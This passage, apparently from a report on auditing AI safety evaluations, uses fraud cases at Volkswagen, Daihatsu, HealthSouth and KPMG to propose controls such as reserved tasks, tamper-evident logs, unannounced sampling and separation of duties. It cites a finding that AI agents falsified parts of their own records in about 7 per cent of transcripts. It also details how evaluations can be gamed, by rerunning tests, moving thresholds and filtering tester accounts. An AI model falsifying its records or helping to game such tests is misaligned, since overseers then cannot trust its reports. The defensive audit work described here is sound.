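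Volkswagen then prepared an order to preserve documents. Before it took effect, a company lawyer told engineers that the order was coming and that they should check what documents they had. Several took this as a hint to delete them. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered. By then Volkswagen had sold roughly 585,000 of the cars in the United States. The US Department of Justice announced that a court had convicted the company of three felonies, including obstruction of justice.

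The software worked because the test was predictable. Staff at an AI company could do something similar by sending requests from the testers' accounts through stricter filters than everyone else's. A difference between the model's behaviour in the test and in ordinary use would be a sign of this. To prevent it, the audit team can keep some *reserved tasks* that the people who prepare the model never see, and send them through the same kind of account as a customer's.

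Reserved tasks also help when staff have trained a model on material like the test. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a model on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of questions similar to those on Chatbot Arena. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but it improved little on other tasks.

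LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the result does not carry over to the live leaderboard, because ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge. That is fair for the leaderboard, but a danger test, like ArenaHard, is often a fixed set of questions. Training could lower its score just as easily, as the Gladstone team warned in 2024. Each use of a reserved task gives more people a chance to see it, so the audit team has to keep writing new ones.

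### Rerunning until the score suits

Even a fair test involves luck, and a team that runs it several times can report the luckiest result. Suppose that a model's true success rate is 30 per cent, the test has 100 tasks with one try at each, and the threshold is 27 per cent. The model's true rate is above the threshold, so an accurate result would hold up the launch. But the number of tasks it solves varies from run to run, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 4.6. A single run has about a 22 per cent chance of scoring below 27. If the team runs the test five times, the chance that at least one run scores below 27 is 1 − 0.776⁵, or about 72 per cent.

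As with repeated tries at one task, the chance that something with probability *p* each time happens at least once in *n* independent trials is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Number of tries or runs | Chance that the model solves a task at least once (*p* = 30%) | Chance that at least one run falls below the threshold (*p* = 22.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 22% |
| 3 | 66% | 53% |
| 5 | 83% | 72% |
| 10 | 97% | 92% |

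A company can therefore make a dangerous model look safe by allowing few tries at each task, running the whole test many times and choosing which runs to report. If it had to report all five runs, their average would fall below the threshold only about 6 per cent of the time.

These figures assume that every task is equally uncertain. If the model always solves the same 30 tasks and always fails the other 70, every run will score 30 and the team gains nothing by rerunning the test. Real tests probably fall between these two cases, but a team can get a wider choice of scores by also adjusting the prompts between runs.

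Singh and colleagues found a similar practice on Chatbot Arena, where companies wanted the highest score. LMArena let companies test unreleased models under false names. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4 and did not have to publish the scores of those it dropped. Even if all 27 were equally good, the highest score would on average be above their true level. To show this on the live site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

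LMArena answered that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference is only noise. That is true, but a company that picks the higher of two scores is exploiting that noise. LMArena has a stronger argument about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulations put the advantage at about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. As LMArena points out, the result depends on how much spread they assumed. LMArena's own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as people vote on the released model.

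Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. LMArena says that its policy, published in March 2024, let any company test models privately, and that it publishes a score only for the model the company releases. The programmer Simon Willison replied that a company could still enter dozens of models, publish the best one and not disclose the rest.

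For safety tests, the most important part of LMArena's defence is that new votes correct a lucky score. But a company may finish a danger test before launch and never repeat it on that model, so a lucky pass can stand uncorrected for as long as the model is on sale.

Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to cap the number of variants a company can test at once, perhaps at three. In a safety audit, the test plan would fix the number of runs, and the testers would report all of them, including any they abandoned. A crashed script is a good reason to restart a run, but scripts should crash about as often on runs that were going well as on runs that were going badly. If the testers rerun the test only after bad scores, the auditor should suspect gaming. The auditor can also compare the number of reported runs with records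 of the team's computing time, provided the testers can't edit those records.

### Moving the threshold afterwards

Once the result is in, staff can reinterpret the score without changing it. They might throw out some tasks as too easy, or decide that the "meaningful" help their framework warns about means more help than this model gave.

Many frameworks leave room for such arguments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes Microsoft's framework, which uses qualitative thresholds because they offer "important flexibility" while the science of testing is young. This is reasonable, and a company may have good grounds to revise a threshold that no longer reflects the danger. All twelve frameworks provide for updates. A numerical threshold is harder to reinterpret, but it gives staff an exact figure to get under, for example by rerunning the test. The European Union's code of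 practice asks for measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

Changing a threshold between the first result and the sign-off is a sign of gaming, and needs a much better explanation than a change made six months earlier. The simplest control is a rule that any change applies only from the next model onwards. If the company believes the old threshold was plainly wrong, it can report the result under both versions to someone with no stake in the launch. If the hypothetical company with the biology threshold raised it from 50 to 55 per cent after the model scored 52, the report would show its board that the model failed under the old threshold and passed under the new one.

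### Daihatsu and the blind rerun

Staff at Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary that makes small cars, seem to have cheated for decades without an order from anyone senior, whereas supervisors at Volkswagen ordered the cheating. After a tip to an outside body exposed cheating in Daihatsu's safety tests, the company appointed an Independent Third-Party Committee in 2023 to investigate. In the summary of its report, *調査報告書（概要版）* (2023), the committee counted 174 irregularities, which dated back to 1989 and became more common from 2014. According to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023), they spanned 25 categories of test, 64 models and three engines.

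Most of the irregularities (143) were false entries in the test reports sent to the authorities. For one hybrid car, staff had no time and no vehicle left to run a side-impact test on the driver's side, so they submitted the passenger-side result twice. Another tester ran a pedestrian-protection test faster than the rules allowed, which made it harder to pass. The car still passed, but the tester recorded a lower speed to avoid having to explain the real one.

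In another 28 cases, staff altered the car or the test equipment. They cut notches into the back of a door panel so it would break without leaving sharp edges. The crash and the measurements were real, but the cars that customers bought had no notches. In other models, the airbags were supposed to go off when a control unit sensed the impact. The unit was not ready in time for the test, so staff set off the airbags with a timer. In the remaining three cases, they tampered with the original data.

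The committee put much of the blame on the schedule. Daihatsu prided itself on developing cars quickly, and its timetables assumed that nothing would go wrong. When design work ran late, it cut into the time for certification tests, which came last. Each crash test destroyed a car, and the company limited the number of cars to save money, so the testers felt they had to pass the first time. "'No failure can be forgiven' -- that was the kind of mindset", the committee's chair said in AFP's *Toyota subsidiary to halt all shipments over rigged safety tests*. Around 2019 and 2020, two departments warned a meeting that included top management that making the test cars match the production cars would require a longer schedule, and the company added two weeks.

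Daihatsu's Independent Third-Party Committee described those involved as ordinary employees in a desperate position. It found almost nobody above group leader who had taken part. It held the executives responsible for pushing fast development without any precautions against cheating. Many staff had told themselves that the cars were safe and only the paperwork was wrong.

They may have been largely right about the cars. Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) reported in *ダイハツ工業（株）の型式指定申請における不正行為の報告について* (2023) that Daihatsu had rechecked 142 domestic cases and cleared 141, with one possible failure still under investigation. But Daihatsu did these checks itself, and until then nobody could have known from the test reports which car had the problem.

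From 2013 on, the same department ran the test, wrote up the raw data and filled in the official report for many of the crash tests. Cheating was easy because no one else compared the report with the raw data. The company's internal audits did not pick up that this check was missing.

An AI company can add such a check with a *blind rerun*, in which a second team repeats all or part of a test without knowing the first team's scores. If it knew them, it might stop as soon as its own results matched. The rerun also has to be large enough to distinguish gaming from luck. For the model with a true success rate of 30 per cent, two ungamed runs of 100 tasks will differ by more than six points about a third of the time, so a first score of 26 and a second of 32 are weak evidence of gaming. With 1,000 tasks each, ungamed runs would differ by more than about four points only one time in twenty.

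A rerun that follows the original plan exactly will repeat the plan's weaknesses, such as too few attempts or missing tools. After the planned rerun, the second team should have some time to try to raise the score in any way it likes. If it succeeds, the company should judge the model on the higher score.

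## Keeping records complete and out of the audited team's hands

The evaluation team usually makes and stores the records that auditors rely on, so it can mislead them without forging anything. It can choose which transcripts the auditors read, or let an automatic clean-up delete the logs of a run it abandoned. Managers can coach staff before their interviews. If they learn in advance which test the auditors will examine, they can tidy up that one and ignore the rest.

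### HealthSouth and the auditors' threshold

In March 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, sued HealthSouth, a healthcare company with more than 1,800 facilities. The SEC alleged in its *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* that HealthSouth overstated its earnings by at least $1.4 billion between 1999 and mid-2002. It also alleged that when a quarter's earnings fell short of Wall Street's expectations, the founder and chief executive, Richard Scrushy, told managers to "fix it", and senior accounting staff met to agree on false entries.

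The staff knew that their outside auditors questioned additions to a facility's fixed assets, such as equipment, only above a certain dollar amount. They therefore spread about $800 million of invented assets over many facilities and kept the additions below that amount. They also varied the figures, because identical increases would have looked suspicious. To raise earnings, they mostly altered an account that held estimates of how much of each bill insurers would not pay. Estimates leave less of a paper trail than ordinary sales.

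When the auditors did question one addition, staff altered the invoice for a real purchase at another facility to match it. The ledgers listed the invented assets as "AP Summary". If the auditors asked for a ledger, staff generated a new copy that replaced this label with the name of a specific asset the facility did not have and kept the amount the same.

HealthSouth's own auditors could see even less. Teresa Sanders, the chief auditing officer until November 1999, had no access to the corporate books, according to her testimony in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Financial Collapse of HealthSouth* (2004). The chief financial officer also turned off her computer access to the facilities' ledgers, so she had to collect paper copies. In autumn 1999, more than three years before the SEC sued, Diana Henze, a vice-president of finance, reported suspected fraud to the compliance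 department, but the official who took the complaint could not get the records needed to check it.

By October 2003, 15 former HealthSouth officers had pleaded guilty to federal charges, including all five of its chief financial officers. The SEC (2005) announced a final judgment that included a $100 million penalty and an inspector general who would report to the board's audit committee. The company neither admitted nor denied the SEC's allegations. Scrushy was acquitted of criminal charges (Los Angeles Times, *Judge Throws Out Fraud Claims Against HealthSouth’s Ex-CEO*). He later settled the civil case for $81 million and a permanent ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company (SEC, 2007).

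An AI company's auditors could make the same mistake with grades. In the hypothetical biology test, each of the 200 answers is worth half a percentage point. If the auditors check only changes that move the score by more than one point, they will miss ten separate regrades that together lower it from 52 to 47 per cent. They should keep any cut-off secret and also check some changes below it. Borderline grades need extra attention because, like HealthSouth's estimates, they depend on judgement and are hard to prove false.

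### Listing the records and collecting them directly

An auditor can't tell that a file is missing without knowing that it should exist. The auditor can use the test plan to list the expected records before the first run. For each run, the list should include the model's fingerprint, the prompts and settings, a transcript of every attempt, every grade with the grader's name and the time, and any later change to a grade with the reason for it. Three runs of 200 questions with ten attempts each should leave 6,000 transcripts. If the auditor finds only 5,400, the team must account for the missing 600.

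A list also helps when a company is cooperating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave investigators a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps in an earlier set.

The auditor should then copy the records from the systems that created them, using a read-only account that can open every record. If HealthSouth's auditors had printed the ledgers themselves, they would have seen "AP Summary" where the staff's copies named an asset. In an AI company, the auditor should take transcripts from the server that ran the model, not from the folder where the evaluation team prepared its report. Someone outside the team must control the auditor's account, or a manager can switch it off, as HealthSouth's finance chief did with Sanders's account.

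The company can automate much of the copying. Gomez and colleagues point out that a continuous feed of records spares staff from repeated requests for logs and reports. But the feed can fail or omit records, so the auditor should sometimes fetch the same records by hand and compare them with the feed.

### The stolen inspection list at KPMG

The accounting firm KPMG audits other companies, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects a selection of those audits every year. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), whose facts KPMG admitted, describes how senior staff at the firm obtained the board's confidential plans. The PCAOB's 2013 inspections found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits, and the firm made better results a priority. In 2015 it hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB. Sweet brought the list of KPMG audits that the board intended to inspect that year and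 gave it to his superiors at KPMG when they asked for it.

By the time of this first leak, KPMG had locked the workpapers, which document the work behind an audit, for all but two of the audits on the list. The SEC found no sign that anyone altered them.

The second leak came on 28 March 2016, when Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspections leader who had just missed a promotion, phoned a former colleague at KPMG and read out the names of 13 clients. KPMG had already issued its reports on all of them, but auditing standards allowed it 45 days to assemble the final files. Senior partners used the remaining time to have staff review and revise the workpapers for seven banks. One partner told the audit teams that this was routine work on all 35 banks in an internal monitoring programme.

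KPMG had often drawn criticism for how it audited banks' allowances for bad loans, but after the leak, its 2016 inspection results included no comments on the general allowance. The inspectors thought two of the audits were so good that they wanted to know why. When the PCAOB learned of the leak, it inspected ten other bank audits as replacements and found deficiencies in this area in six. The sample was small and the banks were different, but the contrast suggests that advance notice had made a large difference.

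In early 2017 Wada passed on a list of 47 more audits, which were still in progress and so even easier to improve. One KPMG partner who was warned about an inspection suspected where the warning had come from. Her concerns reached the firm's management, which reported the matter to the PCAOB.

KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating on internal training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The criminal cases against six individuals did not last, because an appeals court held in another case that confidential regulatory information of this kind was not "property" under the federal wire-fraud law. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reports that courts then vacated four people's convictions, and the government dropped its charges against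 the two who had gone to trial. One of the six had already served eight months in prison. An AI company should therefore not assume that criminal law will deter someone from leaking its audit plan.

The leaked list did much less damage in 2015, when most of the files were locked, than in 2016, when they were open. KPMG now locks electronic workpapers within two business days of issuing a report. An AI evaluation team can do better by locking each transcript when the attempt ends and each grade when the grader enters it.

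Staff can still prepare for interviews when files are locked. In its training materials, KPMG stressed giving inspectors the "best first answer". Sweet also told some partners why the board had chosen their audits, so they could tailor their replies. Auditors can make coaching less useful by reading the records before the interviews, speaking to testers without their managers present, and asking the testers to find the relevant log on screen rather than describe it.

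Until November 2015, some KPMG staff cheated on training exams by changing the pass mark, which was part of each exam's web link. A few passed with less than 25 per cent of the questions right. An AI company may keep its threshold and scoring rules in a settings file that testers can edit just as easily, so the auditor should check that file as carefully as the grades.

### Logs that staff can add to but not edit

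In an add-only log, a grader who changes her mind adds a new entry with the new grade, the time and her reason, and the original entry stays. Banerjee and Aarne recommend several ways to protect training data that would also suit evaluation logs: storage that allows each item to be written only once, copies in different places, and a rule that no one person can authorise a change. They also suggest recomputing the data's fingerprints periodically to check that they still match.

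Fingerprints can protect the order of entries as well as their content if each new entry includes the fingerprint of the one before it. If someone later alters entry 40 in a log of 1,000, its fingerprint will no longer match the one stored in entry 41. To hide this, the person would have to rewrite entry 41 and every entry after it. An administrator with full control of the log could do that with a short program. The auditor should therefore regularly save the latest fingerprint on a separate system, because a rewritten log will not match it.

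This method shows only that nobody has changed an entry since it went into the log. A tester could still leave out a run or enter a false reason for stopping one. The server that runs the model should write the log automatically, and testers should be able to use the model only through that server. METR found that AI agents had falsified parts of their own records in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, so a log is not proof by itself.

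Staff can also destroy records that never enter the log, such as messages about whether to regrade an answer. Companies often order staff to preserve documents only once an investigation is likely, and by then some people have a reason to disobey. At KPMG, one partner deleted text messages that contained exam answers after receiving such an order during the inquiry into exam cheating, and urged a colleague to do the same and say it was an accident. Volkswagen staff deleted thousands of documents just before a similar order took effect. At HealthSouth, documents relevant to the SEC's inquiry were shredded in a restricted area used by Scrushy and four other executives.

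A standing order avoids this problem because it starts when the company approves the test plan, before anyone knows the score. It should cover messages and drafts as well as official files, and the company should turn off automatic deletion for all of them, since deletion can destroy evidence even when no one means to hide anything. Gomez and colleagues wrote an illustrative audit finding in which a routine retention rule erases key data before investigators can look at it.

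### Drawing an unannounced sample

Once the records are locked, the auditor numbers them and has a computer pick some at random. Nobody outside the audit team should know which records were picked until the auditor has copied the files. If the selection is not random, the selection criteria should also stay secret. KPMG hired a consultant to predict which audits the PCAOB would choose, and Sweet supplied the board's confidential criteria. No one can predict a random draw, but the list of selected records can still leak. The audit team should therefore draw the sample as late as possible, and draw it again if someone who has seen it moves to a team under audit.

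Suppose staff have altered ten of 1,000 transcripts and the auditor reads a random 100. The first altered transcript has a 900 in 1,000 chance of falling outside the sample. If it does, the second has an 899 in 999 chance, and so on. The chance of missing all ten is

(900 ÷ 1,000) × (899 ÷ 999) × … × (891 ÷ 991) ≈ 0.35

The sample therefore has about a 65 per cent chance of including at least one altered transcript. To raise that to 95 per cent, the auditor needs to sample 258 transcripts.

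But a reviewer can read an altered transcript without detecting the change. If she detects only half of the alterations she reads, each altered transcript has about a 5 per cent chance of being both included in the sample of 100 and detected. The chance that she detects at least one of the ten is about 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent.

| Transcripts read, out of 1,000 | Chance that the sample includes an altered one | Chance that the reviewer spots one, if she recognises half |
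|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 40% |
| 258 | 95% | 75% |
| 500 | 99.9% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 99.9% |

These figures assume ten altered transcripts. If only one was altered, a sample of 100 has a 10 per cent chance of including it, and the reviewer has a 5 per cent chance of spotting it.

The auditor can plant altered transcripts to estimate what share of alterations a reviewer recognises. If the reviewer finds 11 of 20, the true rate is probably near half, though 20 is too few for a precise figure. Banerjee and Aarne propose a similar test of whether software that filters training data catches samples its owners know to be malicious.

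This arithmetic doesn't apply if the audited team chooses the sample. A team that knows which ten transcripts it altered can give the auditor the other 990, and the auditor will find no alterations. A larger sample doesn't help unless it includes nearly everything. Sampling also can't catch transcripts that the team left off the list the auditor draws from, so the auditor must first check that the list is complete.

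If the server kept its own copy of each transcript, a program can compare the fingerprints of all 1,000 pairs in seconds and find every difference, so the auditor doesn't need to sample transcripts for later edits. She can then spend her reading time on problems that fingerprints can't detect, such as an unfair grade or a setting that made the test too hard.

The auditor can also look where gaming is most likely. In the biology test, the ten changed grades are all among the 106 fails. To have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, she would need a random sample of 50 from all 200 answers, but only 26 from the fails. She should still read a few passes, because a team that knows she ignores them could hide something there.

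### Reconciling counts between independent systems

A random sample of the reported runs won't reveal a run that the team left out. To find it, the auditor compares the team's count with one from a system that the team doesn't control. In the earlier example, the team should have 6,000 transcripts from three runs. If the server recorded 8,000 attempts, the difference equals one run of 2,000, and the auditor should ask what happened to it.

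US law requires companies with listed shares to make a similar comparison for their assets. Their controls must ensure that someone compares the recorded assets with the actual ones "at reasonable intervals" and acts on any difference. The SEC alleged that HealthSouth's controls failed to do this. Someone who visited the facilities with the ledger could have found that the listed equipment wasn't there.

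HealthSouth's records listed assets that didn't exist, so the right check was to pick an entry and look for the asset. An evaluation team that wants a clean result is more likely to leave something out, so the auditor should start with the server's records and look for each attempt in the team's report. Also checking the report's transcripts against the server's records will catch invented ones.

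The two systems must be independent, because an engineer who can edit both can make the counts agree. The cloud provider's bill is a useful third source, since the company's staff can't change the provider's records.

Many differences will have an innocent cause, such as a crash or a short trial of the test script. The team can avoid arguments about these by recording the purpose of each run before it starts. The auditor may also decide to ignore very small differences, but a team that knew the cutoff was 1 per cent could then remove 60 of the 6,000 transcripts without being questioned. Investigating a few small differences at random would make this riskier.

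### Privacy, security and time

Transcripts of a danger test usually contain little personal information, because testers write the prompts, but staff messages may mention a colleague's health or family. The company can let auditors read all the transcripts but require a stated reason and a second person's approval before they open messages. Some privacy laws limit how long companies may store personal data, so the order against deletion needs an end date. That date should fall well after the model's release, since a fraud may not be discovered for years.

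Security is harder, because a complete archive of a biology test would contain the model's most dangerous answers, and every extra copy increases the risk of theft. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving each auditor access only to what the job requires. General auditors would see policies and ordinary business records. Technical specialists would study the most sensitive material in a *clean room*, a set of monitored computers with no outside network connection and no way to export data. Access can also be limited to a set period and a maximum number of queries. OpenAI used both limits when it let Apollo Research examine the hidden reasoning of two of its models.

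These limits protect the company, but a manager could use them to obstruct an audit by delaying clean-room bookings or setting the query cap too low for a proper sample. The company should agree on the limits before the test starts, and log every request and refusal. Gomez and colleagues say an auditor who can't see enough should offer only "limited assurance", a weaker form of opinion, and explain how the missing evidence affects her conclusions.

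Reading takes up most of an auditor's time. At 15 minutes each, 258 transcripts take about 65 hours, or eight working days, and all 1,000 would take more than six weeks. A sample audit plan by Gomez and colleagues allows 100 days to examine one test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Several auditors could share that work, but a small team could not do it for every test of every new model.

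Transcripts from safety tests take up little storage. If each one is 50 kilobytes, 6,000 of them will fit in 300 megabytes, which is less than many phone apps use. Banerjee and Aarne warn that many of their security measures slow staff down, and that a full record of every training step would probably need far too much storage. But a company can keep every transcript from its safety tests even if it can't record all of its training.

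## Separating the people who build, test and approve

Complete records let an auditor work out afterwards who changed a result, and *separation of duties* makes the change harder to carry out. The company divides a task so that no one person can both make a change and approve it, much as one bank clerk enters a payment and another releases it. Anyone who wants to cheat then needs an accomplice, or a colleague who approves changes without checking them.

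### Five jobs in a release

Five jobs have to be done before a launch: training the model, testing it, scoring the answers, writing the report and approving the release. A company with a small evaluation team can't give each job to different people, but two rules provide most of the protection that full separation would.

One rule is that people who trained the model don't test it, grade its answers, write the report or approve its release. A researcher who also ran the tests could choose which saved copy to test, and could train it on the questions. If he graded the answers he would be judging his own work, and if he wrote the report he would decide which of his model's dangers to mention. The other rule is that the person who approves the release has done none of the earlier work. If she had run the tests, graded the answers or drafted the report, she would be reviewing her own decisions.

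Together these rules separate seven of the ten pairs of jobs. The other three pairs are among testing, scoring and report-writing, which require similar knowledge. The same people can do all three jobs if someone outside the team regrades a sample and compares the report with the server's logs. Daihatsu had no such check on many of its crash tests.

Graders also shouldn't see the running total. In the hypothetical biology test, a grader who knew the total could work out that changing five grades would bring the score below the threshold. Without the total, she can't tell whether changing a grade would change the result. The scoring code and the threshold need at least as much protection as the grades, because a single edit to the code can change all 200 grades.

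Assigning the jobs to different people isn't enough if they all report to the head of research. The same applies to work that staff give to AI agents. If one engineer writes the instructions for both the agent that runs the test and the agent that grades it, that engineer is still doing both jobs.

Staff may also ignore a written rule. Gomez and colleagues cite Boeing audits that found staff had ignored other procedures. It is safer to build the rule into the software, so that the grading tool blocks logins from anyone who trained the model.

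### Who approves a model at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a committee advises and an executive decides. Staff run automated tests on the model and send the results to the committee, called the Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from across the company. The group can determine whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or ask for deeper research. It also reviews the safeguards, then recommends a launch, asks for more evidence or proposes changes. It should keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

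The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The same leadership appoints the group's chair and members to renewable one-year terms, so a member who objects to a launch may soon need the same executive's goodwill to be reappointed. In *Obsolete*'s report *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, a company spokesperson said the short terms balance continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives".

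OpenAI's board can reverse the executive's decision. Its Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until the company resolves safety concerns, according to OpenAI (2025). In the European Union, the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversee the largest risks. The advisory group settles doubtful cases about whether the framework covers a model, so a product manager can't avoid a review simply by calling a new model a minor update, provided that somebody brings the case to the group.

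OpenAI plans to change these rules. In July 2026, it was dealing with an incident in which one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It then found early evidence that another model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's highest threshold for cyberattacks. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework.

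OpenAI had not been monitoring the model behind the Hugging Face breach. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). That may have been an honest error, but it is a good argument for having someone outside research decide which training runs a control covers. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, and said that a framework was in preparation. This would add approval points long before a release.

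It is less clear who now does the testing. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and had given the work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it. A spokesperson told The Next Web that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). For separation of duties, this reporting line matters more than whether there is still a named team. An auditor would want to know whether the people who run the tests also report to Jain, or to someone who is waiting for the results on their own model.

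Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the company's own experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, must then both approve the report and any plans that depend on it. Afterwards they share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of the directors.

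The board and the trust have to approve the report themselves only when the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risk from other developers' models. The extra check makes sense there, because a company under competitive pressure will find that argument attractive. But a report that understated a model's abilities without relying on that argument would need only the two signatures.

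The officer also approves decisions about models, interprets the policy in doubtful cases and receives reports that someone has broken it. A stricter design would split these jobs. Anthropic offsets this by letting staff choose who receives their report, including a director when the complaint is about the officer. It also requires the board to approve changes to the policy, so the officer and the chief executive can't rewrite the rules they apply. However, the policy's governance section doesn't specify who appoints or dismisses the officer. If the officer's job depends on the chief executive, requiring both to approve a decision offers much less protection. The approval procedure also has no rule for what happens if the two disagree.

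Google DeepMind's arrangements are harder to assess. Google (2026) describes a Launch Review forum that approves model releases, and an AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It does not state whether the council can overrule the forum. According to ConductAtlas's summary of the company's framework, an "appropriate corporate governance body" must approve a *safety case* before general release. A safety case is a structured argument that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level.

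The newest version we found of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is from April 2026. A review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the update overall but calls the new governance section "thin" and finds little external accountability.

These documents concentrate on the last of the five jobs. The decision-making rules at OpenAI and Anthropic, which are the more detailed, don't require different people to train and test a model. The companies may well separate these jobs in practice, but an auditor can't assume so from the published rules.

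In an update for the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI also described a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, which approved either company's decisions to deploy models above a certain level of capability. A chief executive can't easily dismiss a reviewer who works for another company. But Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI and sold products built on its models, so both companies had an interest in launching.

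Another weakness of a joint board is that it can review only the launches it hears about. Someone other than the product's manager should be responsible for notifying the board, and the release system should block a model's release until the board's approval is recorded in it.

### Protecting the weights but not the grades

AI companies already have software that can enforce these divisions, but their published commitments mainly address the theft of models. Eleven of the twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* cover the security of *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model.

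OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, describes the company's security measures. OpenAI encrypts the weights of unreleased models, monitors them continuously, logs access to them and uses *multi-party approval*, so one person can't get at them alone. It also screens and trains employees and contractors, and watches for unusual activity on its internal systems. The framework's list of measures doesn't mention evaluation code, grades or test results, though the list is not exhaustive.

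Anthropic's plans come closer. Once its models can automate AI research, the company intends to keep central logs of "all critical AI-development activities" and use AI to search them for problems, including worrying behaviour by human insiders. The logs would cover safety testing if Anthropic counts it as a critical activity.

The policy's recommendations for the whole industry also include controls at that stage on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO", so that even an insider with the highest level of access could do little to help cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. The controls are also designed to prevent misuse or secret modification of a model, rather than changes to its test results.

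*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research institute RAND, is the usual benchmark for security. It grades security in numbered levels by the strength of the attacker each level should stop. Anthropic's recommendations refer to level 4 for models that could help a well-resourced team design new biological weapons. At that level, even well-funded attackers should be unlikely to cause a catastrophe by stealing or altering the model.

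Banerjee and Aarne point out that RAND's report deals with confidentiality, or keeping secrets. They found no equivalent for *integrity*, which means keeping data and systems free from tampering, and so no agreed levels for it. Someone who changes ten grades steals nothing, so a company could protect its weights very well and still let every tester edit the results. Even Banerjee and Aarne's own definition of AI integrity covers only the weights, the training data and the systems that train and run the model, not the results of its tests.

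| Measure | Model weights | Evaluation code, grades and results |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's encryption, multi-party approval and access logs | Protected | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's staff screening and monitoring for unusual activity | Protected | Some protection, if the monitoring covers the grading system |
| Anthropic's planned logs of critical development work | Protected | Protected, if testing counts as critical |
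| Anthropic's recommended controls on all insiders | Protected | Not mentioned |
| RAND's security levels | Protected | Outside their scope |

Extending multi-party approval to evaluations needs no new technology. When an engineer submits a change to the scoring code, the system holds it until a second person approves it, and blocks the engineer from approving it through another account. The system ties the approval to a fingerprint of the exact text, so any later edit cancels the approval. Changes to the threshold, the number of attempts and the list of tools should go through the same steps.

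Whoever administers this system could switch the rule off, so switching it off should also require two people, at least one of them from outside the evaluation team. It is reasonable to make an exception for emergencies. If a script crashes at 3 a.m., one engineer may have to fix it alone, but the system should alert the audit team, and someone else should review the fix before the company relies on the score.

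The test plan should also include advance approval for the second team to access the model. Otherwise, managers who want to launch it could use security restrictions on the weights to block a rerun of the tests.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose that a reviewer catches 70 per cent of bad changes to the scoring code and misses 30 per cent. If a second reviewer is equally good and works independently, she will miss 30 per cent of the changes that got past her colleague. Together they miss

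0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

or 9 per cent. If staff make ten bad changes in a year, about one will get through, compared with three if there were only one reviewer.

Now suppose that the second reviewer is busy, and half the time she signs without reading. She catches only 35 per cent of the bad changes that reach her and misses 65 per cent. The pair now miss

0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195

or 19.5 per cent, which is about two bad changes in ten. The company has lost roughly half the benefit of the second reviewer, but its log still has two signatures on every change.

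Even two careful reviewers may not be independent. Imagine that a fifth of bad changes look correct to anyone with the same training. To catch 70 per cent overall, each reviewer must catch 87.5 per cent of the rest. The pair then miss the whole of that fifth and a small part of the remainder:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125² ≈ 0.21

A third reviewer with the same training would reduce this to only about 20 per cent. Someone with a different background would probably help more, even if less skilled, because she might notice some of the changes that fool the other two.

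Reviewers may also take less care because they know somebody else is checking. If two reviewers working independently each catch 50 per cent of bad changes instead of 70, together they miss 25 per cent, which is only slightly better than the 30 per cent one careful reviewer would miss.

| How the reviewers work | Bad changes that get through |
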